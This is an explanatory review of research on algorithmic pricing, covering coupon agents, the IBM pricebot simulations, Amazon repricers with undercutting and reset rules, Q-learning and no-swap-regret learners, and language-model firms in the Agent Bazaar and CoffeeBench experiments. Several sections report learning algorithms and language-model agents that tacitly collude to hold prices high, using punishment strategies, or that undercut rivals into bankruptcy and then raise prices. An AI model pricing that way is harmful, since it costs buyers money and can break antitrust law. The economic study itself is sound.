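The experiment measured whether people bought, not how much they were willing to pay. But if a customer who saw 20% off last week ignores 12% today, the seller has to offer more or wait. A discount agent that always offers more would train its customers to expect ever larger coupons. The retailer's algorithm instead tended to give smaller coupons to customers who had just received a large one. In the researchers' model, a customer remembers the best recent offer, and the seller profits most by repeating poor offers until the customer has forgotten the last good one, then making a single good offer.

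The Chinese retail platform Alibaba ran a much larger experiment in March and April 2016. According to *The Long-term and Spillover Effects of Price Promotions on Retailing Platforms*, the experiment covered more than 100 million customers and 11,000 retailers, and Alibaba randomly chose who got discounts on products in their shopping carts. UCLA Anderson Review reports that customers afterwards viewed more products and added products to their carts more often, even at retailers that had offered no coupons.

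That may partly reflect greater interest in shopping, but people who have learned that a full cart brings a discount would also behave this way. Dennis Zhang, one of the researchers, said in Olin Business School's *The unintended consequences of tinkering with online prices* (2019) that offering different prices to different customers "may backfire in the long run". Alibaba decided not to expand the programme aggressively. For competing sellers, the spread to other retailers is the most worrying part, because one firm's discount agent may change how buyers treat firms that never give discounts.

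### Algorithms that set prices and advertising bids

Research on algorithms that control price and a second variable has looked at advertising. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms*, simulated two sellers on a site like Amazon. Each seller used Q-learning to choose a price and a bid for the sponsored spot at the top of the search results. Q-learning is a simple method that keeps a running estimate of the profit from each action. Some shoppers looked only at the sponsored spot, and the rest compared all the offers.

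When every shopper compared all the offers, the algorithms settled on a price of about 1.70, compared with a competitive price of about 1.47 and a unit cost of 1. When enough shoppers looked only at the top spot, prices fell below the competitive level. Ordinary competition for the top spot is expensive, and sellers pass the cost on to buyers. The algorithms learned to bid less, which reduced their cost per sale and made a lower price more profitable. Sellers earned more than under ordinary competition even though buyers paid less.

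Data from Amazon are consistent with this result. Zhao and Berman tracked 2,382 search terms for a year and inferred sellers' use of algorithms from how closely their prices moved together. More use of algorithms went with lower prices where shoppers compared few products and higher prices where they compared many. These are correlations, so other differences between the markets could explain them.

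Because the sellers' profits rise, these lower prices are not a race to the bottom. The result also held when each seller used two separate algorithms, one for prices and one for bids, so dividing the decisions between two agents is not enough to cause harm. But both algorithms learned from the seller's total profit, whereas each agent in the constructed examples has a measure that leaves out the unit cost. The simulation also couldn't have produced prices below unit cost, because the lowest price the algorithms could choose was about 1.41.

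## Undercutting, price cycles and resets, in simulation and on Amazon

The repricers and coupon tools described so far cut prices without calculating what a cut will earn. Between 1998 and 2000, a group at IBM studied pricing agents that do. The group expected price wars to be more common among such agents than among people, partly because people find it tedious to compare prices or keep changing them. *Dynamic pricing by software agents* (Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald, 2000) mentions an early pricing agent, used by the bookseller Books.com, that looked up a book's price at Amazon, Barnes & Noble and Borders and charged slightly less than the lowest.

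### Three algorithms in one market

The IBM group simulated five sellers of an identical product with a unit cost of zero. A quarter of the buyers check one seller at random, a quarter check two, and half compare all five. The most that buyers will pay is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each buyer takes the cheapest offer they have seen unless it exceeds their limit. If the sellers formed a cartel, they would all charge 0.5. Half the buyers would accept that price, and each seller would earn 0.05 per buyer in the market.

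With these buyers, the cheapest seller gets 65% of the custom and the most expensive gets 5%. (The paper gives 80% for the cheapest seller, but only 65% fits its description of the buyers and its other results.)

Each seller used one of three algorithms. The game-theoretic algorithm ignores the rivals' current prices. It draws a price at random from a distribution calculated so that, if all five sellers use it, none can gain by pricing differently. The best-response algorithm uses the rivals' current prices to choose the price that will earn the most until another seller makes a change. Both algorithms need detailed information about the buyers. The third uses trial and error, with no information about buyers or rivals. It keeps moving its price in one direction until profit falls, then reverses.

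When all five sellers used the same algorithm, their average profit was 0.0129 with the game-theoretic one, 0.0337 with best response and 0.0387 with trial and error. The trial-and-error sellers had the least information but earned the most, 77% of what a cartel would. *Shopbots and Pricebots* (Greenwald and Kephart, 1999) explains that price wars between these sellers end easily because they usually involve only two sellers and depend on the exact size and timing of their price changes.

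A group of trial-and-error sellers wouldn't last, however. Kephart and colleagues also ran each algorithm against four sellers using another one, and the lone seller earned the following:

| Lone seller's algorithm | Against four game-theoretic sellers | Against four best-response sellers | Against four trial-and-error sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game-theoretic | 0.0129 | 0.0119 | 0.0536 |
| Best response | 0.0185 | 0.0337 | 0.0690 |
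| Trial and error | 0.0134 | 0.0136 | 0.0387 |

Best response earns the most in every column. The first trial-and-error seller to switch to it goes from 0.0387 to 0.0690, more than a cartel member would get, while the other four drop to 0.0225. The last seller still using trial and error earns 0.0136 and would earn 0.0337 by switching. Once all five have switched, each earns 13% less than when they all used trial and error. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each seller's best choice leaves all of them worse off. Kephart and colleagues note that real sellers may lack the information that best response needs, and that the three algorithms compared are among countless possible ones.

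### Why prices jump back up

Five best-response sellers undercut one another until the price reaches about 0.0196, and then prices suddenly jump to 0.5. At a price *p*, the cheapest seller attracts 65% of buyers, and a share 1 − *p* of them are willing to pay that much, so it earns 0.65 × *p* × (1 − *p*). A seller who charges 0.5 instead loses the bargain hunters but keeps 5% of buyers, half of whom accept the price, so it earns 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0125. The two amounts are equal when *p* is about 0.0196. Below that, the next seller earns more by charging 0.5 than by undercutting again. The others soon raise their prices too, which makes undercutting worthwhile again.

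Economists call this pattern an Edgeworth cycle, after Francis Edgeworth, who extended Bertrand's analysis in 1897. In 1988 Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed that it can also arise between two sellers who take turns and plan ahead. Researchers have since found such cycles in petrol prices and online advertising auctions.

Because the unit cost in this simulation is zero, it doesn't show how close the price comes to cost. The version by Greenwald and Kephart does. Converted to dollars, the product costs $50 and every buyer will pay up to $100. A quarter of the buyers choose one of the five sellers at random, and the rest compare all five. The price at which undercutting stops is

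*c* + *w*(*v* − *c*) ÷ (*w* + (1 − *w*)*S*),

where *c* is the unit cost, *v* is the most buyers will pay, *w* is the share who don't compare and *S* is the number of sellers. Here it comes to $53.13. In steps of 20 cents, a price war from $100 down to that point takes about 234 cuts. One seller then returns to $100, and so do the others, until only the cheapest is left at the bottom. That seller can now charge $99.80 and still be the cheapest, which raises its margin from about $3 to almost $50. The next seller to reprice undercuts it, and the cycle starts again.

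Unlike repricers with simple percentage rules, the best-response sellers never sell below cost, because their algorithm accounts for cost. The price averages about $77 over the cycle, much higher than its lowest point. A seller who saw only the last few days of a price war could easily mistake the cycle for a price collapse.

The few buyers who don't compare prices keep the cycle going. If 95% of buyers compared all five offers, the price war would end at $50.52 instead of $53.13, but prices would still jump back to $100. If every buyer compared offers, a seller who raised its price would sell nothing, and the price would stay at cost, as in Bertrand's model.

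### An arms race in repricing speed

Among best-response sellers, the one that reprices most often earns the most because it has the lowest price for more of the cycle. Kephart and colleagues expected this to cause an arms race. In their scenario, Amazon uses a price-comparison site to reprice a million books every day, Barnes & Noble responds by repricing every hour, and Borders every ten minutes. With another dozen sellers, the site could receive more than a billion requests a day from companies that never buy anything. They also noted that if two sellers each set a price only when asked, and did so by requesting the other's price, the requests could go back and forth forever.

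They proposed that comparison sites charge sellers a fraction of a cent per lookup, so that constant repricing would no longer be profitable. But Amazon charges sellers nothing extra for each repricing, and since 2013 it has let repricing companies subscribe to notifications of price changes, which it sends out within seconds.

### What foresight changes

A best-response agent assumes that its rivals will keep their prices fixed, which they never do in a price war. Kephart and colleagues at IBM therefore tried Q-learning, which Zhao and Berman later used for prices and advertising bids. A Q-learner keeps a table with an entry for every combination of the rival's price and its own. Each entry estimates the profit from that choice, including profit in later rounds. In the IBM group's illustrated examples, the discount factor was 0.5, so each entry is this round's expected profit plus half of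 the next round's, a quarter of the one after that, and so on. The agent updates these estimates using the results of each price it tries, and chooses the price with the highest entry for the rival's current price.

In a test with two sellers, two best-response agents earned 0.0892 each. Against a best-response rival, a Q-learner at first undercut in the same way, but once the rival's price fell below 0.196, the Q-learner cut its own price straight to 0.037. The rival then earned more by charging 0.5, and the Q-learner raised its price again to just under that.

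The drop lowers the Q-learner's profit in one round but raises it in the next. With two sellers, the cheaper one gets 87.5% of the customers. An ordinary undercut at 0.196 would earn the Q-learner about 0.138 in that round, while the drop to 0.037 earns only 0.031. In the next round, however, it prices just below 0.5 and earns about 0.219. By skipping the lowest part of the price war, the Q-learner raised its average profit to 0.1089 and its rival's to 0.1076.

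When both sellers used Q-learning, prices never fell below 0.44. One seller earned 0.1254 and the other 0.1171, together 97% of what a two-seller cartel would make. Their strategies never settled completely because each was learning about an opponent that kept changing. With three or more sellers, Q-learning's table of values becomes too large to train.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports a more stable way for Q-learners to keep prices high. The algorithms consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one cut its price, the other punished it with low prices for a limited time, and then both gradually returned to the high price. This also happened with different costs or demand across sellers, with more sellers, and in uncertain markets. Quanta Magazine describes the retaliation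 as a huge, disproportionate price cut. The prospect of a price war deters each agent from undercutting the other.

Not all high prices in simulations come from such threats. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) reviews work on algorithms that have too little memory to punish anyone but still reach high prices because they don't explore enough alternatives. Two identical algorithms without randomness can also test the same prices at the same time, so neither learns what undercutting would earn. A better algorithm would discover undercutting and bring these prices down, whereas prices backed by a credible threat can survive even if both sellers optimise well. When Bichler and colleagues tested pairs of learning algorithms in a market with Bertrand's rules, most pairs ended up with prices close to unit cost.

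### No-swap-regret learning

Some learning algorithms provably lead to competitive prices. The proof depends on regret, which is how much more a seller would have earned by pricing differently while the rival's prices stayed the same. The simplest kind, external regret, measures this against the best single price the seller could have charged in every round. Swap regret allows more selective changes, such as replacing every $100 price with $99 and keeping the other prices the same.

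Maiti, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Bertrand Paradox via Equilibrium Analysis of No-regret Learners*, give the exact definition. Let *p*ₜ be the seller's price in round *t*, *q*ₜ the rival's price, and *u*(*p*, *q*) the seller's profit at those prices. A swap rule φ replaces each price *p* with another price φ(*p*). The swap regret after *T* rounds is the largest value, over all possible swap rules, of

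Σ [*u*(φ(*p*ₜ), *q*ₜ) − *u*(*p*ₜ, *q*ₜ)], added up over rounds 1 to *T*.

A no-swap-regret learner is an algorithm whose swap regret per round approaches zero as the number of rounds, *T*, grows. In the long run, no rule for replacing some of its prices with others would have earned it noticeably more per round.

An example based on the paper's constructions shows why avoiding external regret isn't enough. Suppose a product costs nothing to supply and every buyer will pay up to $100. In each round, two sellers charge the same price and split the buyers equally, but the price varies from round to round. It is $100 in 36.8% of rounds and between $36.79 and $100 in the rest, spread so that the share of rounds with a price of at least *p* is 36.79 ÷ *p*. The average price is $73.58, and each seller earns half of that, $36.79 per buyer in the market.

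A seller who charged a fixed price *p* instead would win all the buyers when the rival charged more, and none when the rival charged less. It would earn at most *p* × 36.79 ÷ *p*, which is again $36.79. Neither seller has any external regret, even though buyers pay nearly three quarters of the monopoly price. But if a seller replaced only its $100 prices with $99.99, it would get every buyer in those rounds instead of half. This would almost double its profit in more than a third of all rounds, so a no-swap-regret learner wouldn't keep charging $100.

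The same reasoning applies to any price well above cost. Maiti and colleagues prove that when two sellers with the same unit cost both use no-swap-regret learners, each earns a long-run average profit of at most one price step times the number of buyers. For the two console stores, with prices in whole cents and 1,000 buyers a month, that is at most $10 a month toward fixed costs of $5,000.

When costs differ, the seller with the higher cost earns nothing. In some of the paper's experiments, the market price fell well below that seller's cost. With costs of 0 and 1, the most common price was about 0.8, although the lower-cost seller could have charged almost 1 and still made every sale. The learning rates affected how far the price fell.

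With two sellers, the guarantee holds only if both use such an algorithm. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues studied a seller who commits to a no-swap-regret learner, or any other algorithm without external regret, and a second seller who then looks for the most profitable response. The second seller can ignore the first and draw prices at random from a fixed distribution. Quanta Magazine reports that the best distribution gives surprisingly high probabilities to very high prices and lower probabilities to a wide range of cheaper ones. The first seller's algorithm learns to charge high prices too, because it does well with them, and the second seller profits from undercutting it now and then. Both earn nearly the same, and neither can do better by switching to another algorithm. This involves no threat, because the second seller doesn't react to the first seller's prices and so can't punish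 it.

More competitors make high prices harder to sustain. Maiti and colleagues prove that in markets with three or more sellers, two no-swap-regret learners are enough to bring the price to unit cost. Even if the sellers avoid only external regret, the most they can earn together shrinks exponentially as their number grows, and in the paper's calculations this maximum was negligible with more than five sellers.

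*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes a statistical test that a regulator could apply to the data an algorithm collects, to check whether it prices this way. But few sellers have a reason to want an algorithm that does. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that algorithms that look for cooperation instead are easy to build, and that simple cooperative strategies can also emerge from learning.

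### What repricers did on Amazon

Most sellers on Amazon use much cruder software. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, by Leon Musolff, is based on data from a company that adjusts prices for independent sellers there. The company received 1.33 billion notifications of price changes for about 860,000 products between August 2018 and March 2020.

Undercutting is common in the data. According to the working paper that preceded the published article, 78% of price changes were cuts, and the median change was two cents. With that share of cuts, prices would stay level only if the average increase were about three and a half times as large as the average cut.

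Yet the median markup was 18.62% of the price, after the cost of the item and Amazon's fees for the sale. This figure comes from about 3.3 million sales by the repricing company's own clients, who reported their costs themselves. It doesn't account for storage or subscription fees, and a median doesn't show how many sellers were losing money. But it does rule out a general collapse of prices to unit cost among these sellers, even though they used repricers.

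Prices fell when a seller turned on a repricer. In the published version, the seller's own price dropped by 16.93% and the market price by 9.67%. In Musolff's online appendix, neither the seller's price nor the lowest price on the market moved much in the two weeks before the change. On the first day with the repricer, the seller's price was already about 7% lower, while the lowest price hadn't changed. The two were down by about 12% and 4.5% after 15 days, and by about 15% and 9% after 60 days. The repricer apparently first brought an expensive offer down to its rivals' level, and the rivals then lowered their own prices.

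Sellers chose when to turn on the software, so the figures may partly reflect other changes they made at the same time. The working paper and the published version also used different methods and samples, and some of their results differ considerably:

| Result | Working paper | Published version and appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's own price after turning on a repricer | Fell 5.2% at once | Fell 16.93% |
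| Market price | No immediate change, then fell for two months | Fell 9.67% |
| Seller's profit | Rose 39.7% at first, back to the old level after six weeks | Fell, in a small and unusual group |
| Market price when a seller used resets | 1.94% higher on days with a reset | Eventually 11.4% higher, with fewer than six serious competitors |

The price figures are compatible, because the working paper's 5.2% measures the immediate jump and the published figures cover a longer period. The profit figures are harder to reconcile. The working paper had profit data for only 1,781 offers from 81 sellers. The appendix has them for 4,035 offers, but in that sample even the fall in the seller's own price was small and not statistically significant. Musolff also warns that sellers who report their costs are probably more sophisticated than most. Neither version gives good evidence that a repricer raises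 profit for long.

### Resetting rules

Two repricers that undercut each other soon push the price down to one of the sellers' minimums. Repricing companies therefore offer resetting rules, which regularly raise a seller's price to encourage rivals to follow. One kind undercuts until the next cut would reach the seller's minimum, then raises the price to a maximum.

Suppose seller A's rule resets its price from $14 to $20, and seller B stays one cent below A with a minimum of $12. The two undercut each other until the price is close to $14, then A jumps to $20 and B follows to $19.99. If B's minimum were $15 instead, B would stop there and A would stay at $14.99, never reaching the $14 that triggers its reset. A reset triggered by price therefore works only if the rival is willing to keep undercutting until the price reaches the trigger.

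Other rules reset prices at fixed times. Musolff found that all the repricing tools in the comparison offered undercutting and most offered some kind of reset. Informed's "Smart Price Reset" raises the price to the maximum during the hours with the fewest past sales, when an uncompetitive price costs the seller least. SellerSnap's "Yo-Yo" rule can hold the price at the maximum for 20 minutes in every three hours. Sellers evidently use such settings, since nearly all of the 434,438 cycles in the working paper's data that lasted about a day had their reset at night, mostly around 4 a.m. Chicago time.

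A cycle can also run much faster and at a comfortable margin. In one case from the working paper, an independent seller competed with Amazon itself on a running shoe. Amazon matched the seller's price, the seller undercut Amazon, and each took three to four minutes on average to respond. After the price had fallen by about ten cents, Amazon raised it and the seller followed. A full cycle took an hour and 40 minutes on average, and at the average price the seller kept 35% of each sale, or $34.21. In the IBM simulations, price wars among best-response sellers cut margins almost to zero before prices recovered.

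Resets raise rivals' prices. The working paper tested this by using occasions when the repricing company's system was overloaded and skipped resets that sellers had scheduled. On days when the reset went ahead, the seller's own price was 7.74% higher than on days when it was skipped, and competitors' prices were 1.23% higher. The published version instead tracks the market price after a seller adopts a resetting rule. The price was about 3% higher after 30 days and 8% higher after 90, before reaching the 11.4% increase shown in the table.

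### Why prices may fall first and rise later

Musolff's model of how these rules spread starts with sellers who keep their prices fixed, each paired at random with a competitor. An undercutting rule is cheap and easily beats a fixed price, so it spreads first. As it becomes common, undercutters meet each other more often and compete down to unit cost. Sellers then have a reason to pay more for a resetting rule, which earns well against an undercutter. Average prices rise slightly at first, then fall below their starting level, and later rise above it. The initial rise happens because an undercutter facing a fixed-price seller stays just below that seller's price, whereas when two fixed-price sellers meet, the sale is made at the lower of their two prices.

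When an undercutter competes with a resetter, the average price is close to the monopoly price. The resetter chooses the top and bottom of the cycle, and earns the most when selling to the whole market would be equally profitable at both. In the working paper's example, the unit cost is zero and the number of buyers is 20 minus the price, so a monopolist would charge 10. The resetter lets the price fall from 16 to 4, a range whose midpoint is also 10. Selling to all 4 buyers at a price of 16 would earn 64, the same as selling to all 16 buyers at a price of 4.

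Two resetters can't keep such a cycle going in the model, because either could hold its price just below the point at which the other resets and take all the buyers. An undercutting rule can't hold its price there, since it always follows its rival back up. Two resetters therefore end at unit cost, as two undercutters do.

If a share γ of sellers undercut and the rest reset, the share of mixed pairs is 2γ(1 − γ), which is at most half. With the values in the working paper's simulation, about 79% of sellers end up undercutting and 21% resetting. About a third of pairs are then mixed and have an average price near 10, while the other two thirds sell at cost and make no profit. The overall average price is about 3.4, roughly five times the average of 0.67 before anyone repriced.

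Real sellers aren't this badly off, because their repricers' minimum prices are usually above cost and because they can leave the market, whereas sellers in the model can only switch rules. The history of Amazon prices fits the first part of the prediction better than the second. In the working paper's price histories of 10,000 best-selling products, both price wars and cycles became much more common after Amazon began sending out notifications of price changes in 2013. But the published version describes cycling as "still relatively rare", even among products with at least one repricing seller. The detection method misses some cycles because it requires at least seven downward steps and four cycles in a row.

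Cycles are also harder to sustain when many sellers offer the same product. When the appendix includes these crowded markets in the analysis, resets affect market prices less strongly and less consistently. If two or more sellers undercut the lowest price, they keep following each other even after a third seller resets, so the price stays low.

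## A simulated market in which language-model firms went bankrupt

The best-response sellers in IBM's simulations never sold below cost, and the typical sale by a repricing client on Amazon still earned a sizable markup. Firms run by language models did much worse when they competed for a simulated year in a Princeton University experiment. In some markets, nearly all of them went bankrupt (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026, *Agent Bazaar*).

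### Five firms with $500 each

In each run, five firms sell an identical good for 365 days, and the same language model makes the decisions for all five. Every day, each firm sets its price, decides how many units to buy from a supplier at $1 each, and pays $2 in overhead plus a charge of 5% of its cash. A firm whose cash falls below zero closes permanently, and no new firm replaces it. There is no discount agent, so the list price is the net price.

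The model running each firm receives the firm's cash, stock and unit cost, some of the prices rivals charged the day before, and the firm's own results for the last three days. It writes out its reasoning before it decides.

The buyers are simple programs. About 30 arrive each day, and each one checks randomly chosen firms and buys from the cheapest. The researchers varied whether buyers compared one, three or all five firms, and ran each combination of settings three times.

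If 30 buyers split evenly, each firm sells six units a day and has to recover 33 cents of overhead on each. The break-even price is therefore about $1.33 before the cash charge, if the firm sells everything it orders. A firm that orders ten units a day and sells six has to charge $2 to break even.

The daily charge of 5% of a firm's cash quickly drains its reserve, though it can't bankrupt the firm by itself because it takes only a share of what remains. On the first day it takes $25, more than 12 times the overhead. A firm with six sales a day would have to price each sale at $5.50 to keep its $500. At $2 it earns $4 a day before the cash charge, so its cash shrinks toward $80, where the charge is also $4.

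### Thirteen of fifteen Gemini firms failed

When buyers compared three firms and no firm had special instructions, the three models had very different results. With three runs of five firms, the published bankruptcy rates of 0.87, 0.67 and 0 correspond to these numbers:

| Model | Bankrupt firms | Final average price |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13 of 15 | $3.42 |
| GPT 5.4 | 10 of 15 | $3.69 |
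| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 15 | $1.94 |

Karten and colleagues report that the Gemini firms undercut one another until they were selling below unit cost. Only two firms survived. Since they describe a single survivor in most runs, the third run probably ended with no firms.

Final prices were high because the surviving firms raised them once their competitors had gone. Buyers in the Gemini market ended up paying 76% more than those in the Sonnet market, where five firms were still competing. This is the harm that antitrust authorities associate with predatory pricing, although no firm had instructions to drive out its rivals. In a real market, a price of more than three times the unit cost would probably attract new sellers, which the simulation doesn't allow.

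Sonnet's firms survived at a price of $1.94, which is well above break-even and leaves a margin of 48% of the price. The researchers describe the margins as thin, but it was the daily profits that were small, at about $3.64 per firm before the cash charge. The competitive price in this market is close to $1, because every buyer compares several offers for the same good. Sonnet's firms apparently survived by competing less fiercely than Bertrand's model predicts. Bichler and colleagues also found that language-model agents can easily keep prices above the competitive level.

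Five firms that priced exactly as Bertrand's model predicts would each lose $2 a day and eventually go bankrupt. A firm in this market can therefore go bankrupt without pricing badly, although selling below $1 is proof of bad pricing.

### Why collapse is likelier when buyers compare more firms

The number of firms that each buyer compares determines how many customers a firm can win by cutting its price. Suppose all five firms charge different prices. If each buyer looks at one firm, every firm gets a fifth of the buyers whatever it charges. If each buyer looks at three, the cheapest firm is among them 60% of the time and wins all of those sales. The second cheapest gets 30% of buyers and the third 10%. The two most expensive firms sell nothing, because any group of three includes a cheaper firm. If buyers look at all five, the cheapest firm gets everyone.

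The last column of this table shows what a firm would earn, before the cash charge, by cutting its price to $1.90 while the other four stay at $2. If all five charge $2, each earns $4.

| Firms each buyer compares | Daily sales, from cheapest to most expensive firm | Daily profit after a cut to $1.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | $3.40 |
| 3 | 18, 9, 3, 0, 0 | $14.20 |
| 5 | 30, 0, 0, 0, 0 | $25.00 |

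A 5% price cut lowers profit in the first market and multiplies it by six in the third. It also leaves the other firms with few or no customers, so they have to respond quickly.

Greater price visibility makes collapse more likely, as Bertrand's model predicts, because buyers who compare all five offers follow Bertrand's rule exactly. Karten and colleagues call this result counterintuitive. They also suggest another cause, that firms price more aggressively when they see more of their competitors' prices. They describe the limit on visibility as applying to both firms and buyers, so the experiment can't separate the two causes. The change in buyers' behaviour would be enough to produce the effect even if firms saw the same information throughout.

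The market in which buyers look at only one firm is a useful control because rivals can't take customers by charging less. Even when three of the five firms there had instructions to hold their prices, three of 15 Gemini firms went bankrupt, as did two GPT firms and two Sonnet firms. Since they didn't lose buyers to cheaper rivals, these firms must have charged too little or ordered more than they could sell. Average prices in this market were as low as $1.46 in the Gemini runs with stabilising firms. At that price a firm's cash shrinks toward about $15, so one large unsold order could bankrupt it.

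The effect of comparison also depends on the good being identical. Differences between goods seem more likely to make the failures milder, because they give firms less reason to undercut each other, although the researchers expect the complexity of real markets, including these differences, to make the failures worse. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) found that small Gemini and Claude models kept prices high in a market with four firms selling different goods.

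### Firms with instructions to hold their price

The first remedy was to prompt a firm to act as a "price anchor", never to sell below its unit cost plus overhead, not to follow competitors' price cuts, and to order only what it expected to sell. The firm also saw its best past days, ranked by a combination of profit and the health of the market. Karten and colleagues call this a stabilising firm, and tested markets in which none, one, three or all five firms were stabilising.

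When buyers compared three firms and three of the five firms had the stabilising prompt, more than 80% of firms still went bankrupt with Gemini or GPT. When all five had it, only one of 15 Gemini firms did. When buyers compared all five firms, at least ten of 15 firms went bankrupt with every model, even though all of them had the prompt.

This includes Sonnet, which had no bankruptcies when buyers compared three firms. Its prices also became erratic, with the paper's measure of volatility rising from 0.04 in the earlier market to 5.60 when buyers compared all five firms and only one firm was stabilising. The researchers conclude that a model's tendency to crash depends on its pricing strategy as well as on the market. That is fair for the market with three comparisons, but with five the market mattered more than the choice of model.

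The sales figures in the table help explain why holding a price is dangerous. Suppose three stabilising firms charge $2 and two other firms charge less. If buyers compare three firms, the two cheaper firms get 27 of the 30 daily buyers, and each stabilising firm gets one. That sale earns $1 toward $2 of overhead, and after the cash charge each stabilising firm runs out of money on day 64. If buyers compare all five firms, a stabilising firm at $2 sells nothing as long as any other firm charges $1.99.

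A firm with no sales and no new orders keeps 95% of its cash each day and then pays $2. After *t* days it has

540 × 0.95ᵗ − 40

dollars, which falls below zero on day 51. Without the 5% charge, $500 would cover the overhead for 250 days.

Suppose all five firms follow the prompt, but one settles on $1.99 and the other four on $2. If nobody changes their price, the four charging $2 go bankrupt within two months, even though every price is far above cost. The published bankruptcy rates for this market could therefore include many firms that failed without any race to the bottom. The prompt makes this more likely because it forbids firms from matching the lower price, the only response that would save them.

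The cash charge is the least realistic part of the design. A business that lost 5% of its cash every day would lose almost 80% in a month, before paying for anything. If a firm without customers had 250 days instead of 51, it would have more time to notice the problem and try another price. Running the simulation without the charge would be easy and would show how many of the bankruptcies the charge causes.

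When buyers compared three firms, GPT's bankruptcy rate rose from 0.67 with no stabilising firms to above 0.80 with three, although the paper says that stabilising firms reduced bankruptcies for all models. The stabilising firms may have failed because they lost their customers to the other two, as in the example above, but the difference may also be due to chance. A rate above 0.80 means that at least 13 of 15 firms went bankrupt, compared with ten without stabilising firms. If it was 13, a gap this large would occur by chance about 39% of the time, even if each firm's fate were independent of the others'. Firms in the same run affect one another, so three runs are even weaker evidence than 15 separate firms would be. The difference between Gemini's 13 bankruptcies and Sonnet's none is much too large to dismiss as chance.

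Even where the prompt worked, it isn't clear which part helped. The instruction to order less could prevent bankruptcies without any change in prices, and the list of best days gave the firm a longer memory than its competitors had. Testing each part separately would show how much of the improvement came from holding the price. If real competitors agreed to hold their prices, they could violate antitrust law.

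### The trained model

For the second remedy, the researchers trained a model for the role. They chose Qwen 3.5 9B, an open model much smaller than the other three, and used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat decisions that led to good results. Training took about 24 hours over 27 rounds, each with 32 simulated markets. At first, all five firms in each market were stabilising firms. As more firms survived, the program replaced some of the stabilising firms with ordinary competitors run by an untrained copy of the same model.

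The share of firms that survived rose from 21% to 87%, and prices settled near $2. Survival among the untrained competitors rose from 0% to 68%. Karten and colleagues consider this the key result because the trained firms seemed to protect the whole market by providing a credible price floor. This explanation is plausible, since a firm whose competitors always charge $2 can win most of the buyers at $1.95 and has no reason to go lower.

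However, each training market lasted only 32 days, compared with 365 in the main experiment. With the published settings, a firm that sold nothing would have about $65 on day 32 and would count as a survivor. A trained firm that held its price at $2 and sold one unit a day would have about $80, and would go bankrupt a month later. The 68% therefore shows that most of the untrained firms avoided heavy losses for a month. These figures don't show whether the untrained or trained firms would have lasted a year.

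The starting figure of 0% is also hard to interpret. According to the paper's training schedule, all five firms were stabilising until survival passed 60%. Survival started at 21%, so the first rounds should have had no ordinary competitors to count. The 0% may come from a separate test, or it may be how the software recorded an empty group.

If the result is real, those firms must have lost about $6 a day before the cash charge to use up $500 within 32 days. The cheapest of five firms, with 18 sales a day, would lose that much at a price of about 78 cents. But a firm that sold at exactly $1 would lose just as much by ordering four more units a day than it sold. Survival rates alone don't show whether a price war or poor stock control caused the losses, so it would help to see each firm's prices and orders.

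The paper also says the trained model kept the market stable when ordinary competitors outnumbered it. But the evidence it gives comes from a stage of training in which three of the five firms were stabilising firms, which is a majority. This result doesn't show whether one trained firm would be enough to protect a real market. The researchers acknowledge that they trained the model only against a fixed opponent, and that it might do worse against competitors that keep adapting.

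Their claim that the small model outperforms every larger one they tested is based on a combined score that includes results from a separate experiment on fraud. For price crashes alone, they report a stability score that multiplies the share of surviving firms by a measure of how steady prices were. Training raised this score from 0.39 to 0.64 when all five firms were stabilising and to 0.62 in mixed markets.

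### Later experiments

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment independently. Swarms' *Open Agent Bazaar*, from the developers of a framework for building AI agents, provides software to do so but reports no results of its own. The software runs for 15 days by default. With the paper's cash settings, a firm with no sales would still have about $210 then, so a default run could make a failing market look safe. The software also leaves out the trained model.

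In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues at Google DeepMind cite *Agent Bazaar* but study a different market, in which agents bid for the right to carry out one step of a task and then sell the result to the next agent. They argue that competition between exact copies of an agent pushes profit to zero, leaving owners no reason to take part. When agents differed in their costs or methods, they could make a profit while the market still worked well. The firms in *Agent Bazaar* are close to exact copies, with the same model, unit cost and starting cash, and they can't sit out a bad period without paying overhead. Giving them different costs would help test whether the crash depends on their similarity.

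In another simulated market, losses were common but bankruptcies were rare. *CEO Arena* (2026) put eight language-model agents and a rule-based agent in charge of competing firms. Of 216 firms, 145 finished with a negative profitability score, but only 16 went bankrupt. The rule-based agent lost $47,300 on average and still did better than five of the eight language models. *Agent Bazaar* has no such rule-based baseline. Testing a simple program that always charged $2 and ordered as much as it had sold the day before would show how hard it is to survive in that market.

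Newer models have done better in a more complex economy. In *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), six firms grow, roast and sell coffee for 90 days, with two competing at each stage. The model being tested runs one of the roasters, and all the firms can message one another. Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the cost of goods sold) of 52%, and GPT-6 Astra kept 40%. Gemini 3.8 Flash kept 8% and lost $210 on average, though its results varied so much between runs that the loss is hard to distinguish from breaking even.

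This is not a replication, because each tested model faces only one direct competitor, which is always run by Claude Sonnet 5.5. The firms also have far more time to recover from mistakes. Each starts with $7,000, and a roaster that did nothing for all 90 days lost $2,806, whereas an idle firm in *Agent Bazaar* would be bankrupt after 51 days.

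## When language-model agents keep prices high instead

Gemini 3 Flash ran the least successful firms in *Agent Bazaar*, where 13 of 15 went bankrupt. The model can also keep prices close to the most buyers will pay. Bichler and colleagues got both high and low prices from it, depending on what information they gave it and how they asked for its answer.

In their main market, two sellers offer identical goods to 1,000 buyers in each round, and all the buyers choose the cheaper seller. On the prompts' price scale, a unit costs the seller €2.00 and no buyer pays more than €7.20. Most agents choose from 21 prices, 26 cents apart. If the sellers compete as in Bertrand's model, the price ends up between €2.00 and €2.52. The market doesn't accept prices below €2.00, so prices can fall to unit cost, but sellers can't sell at a loss.

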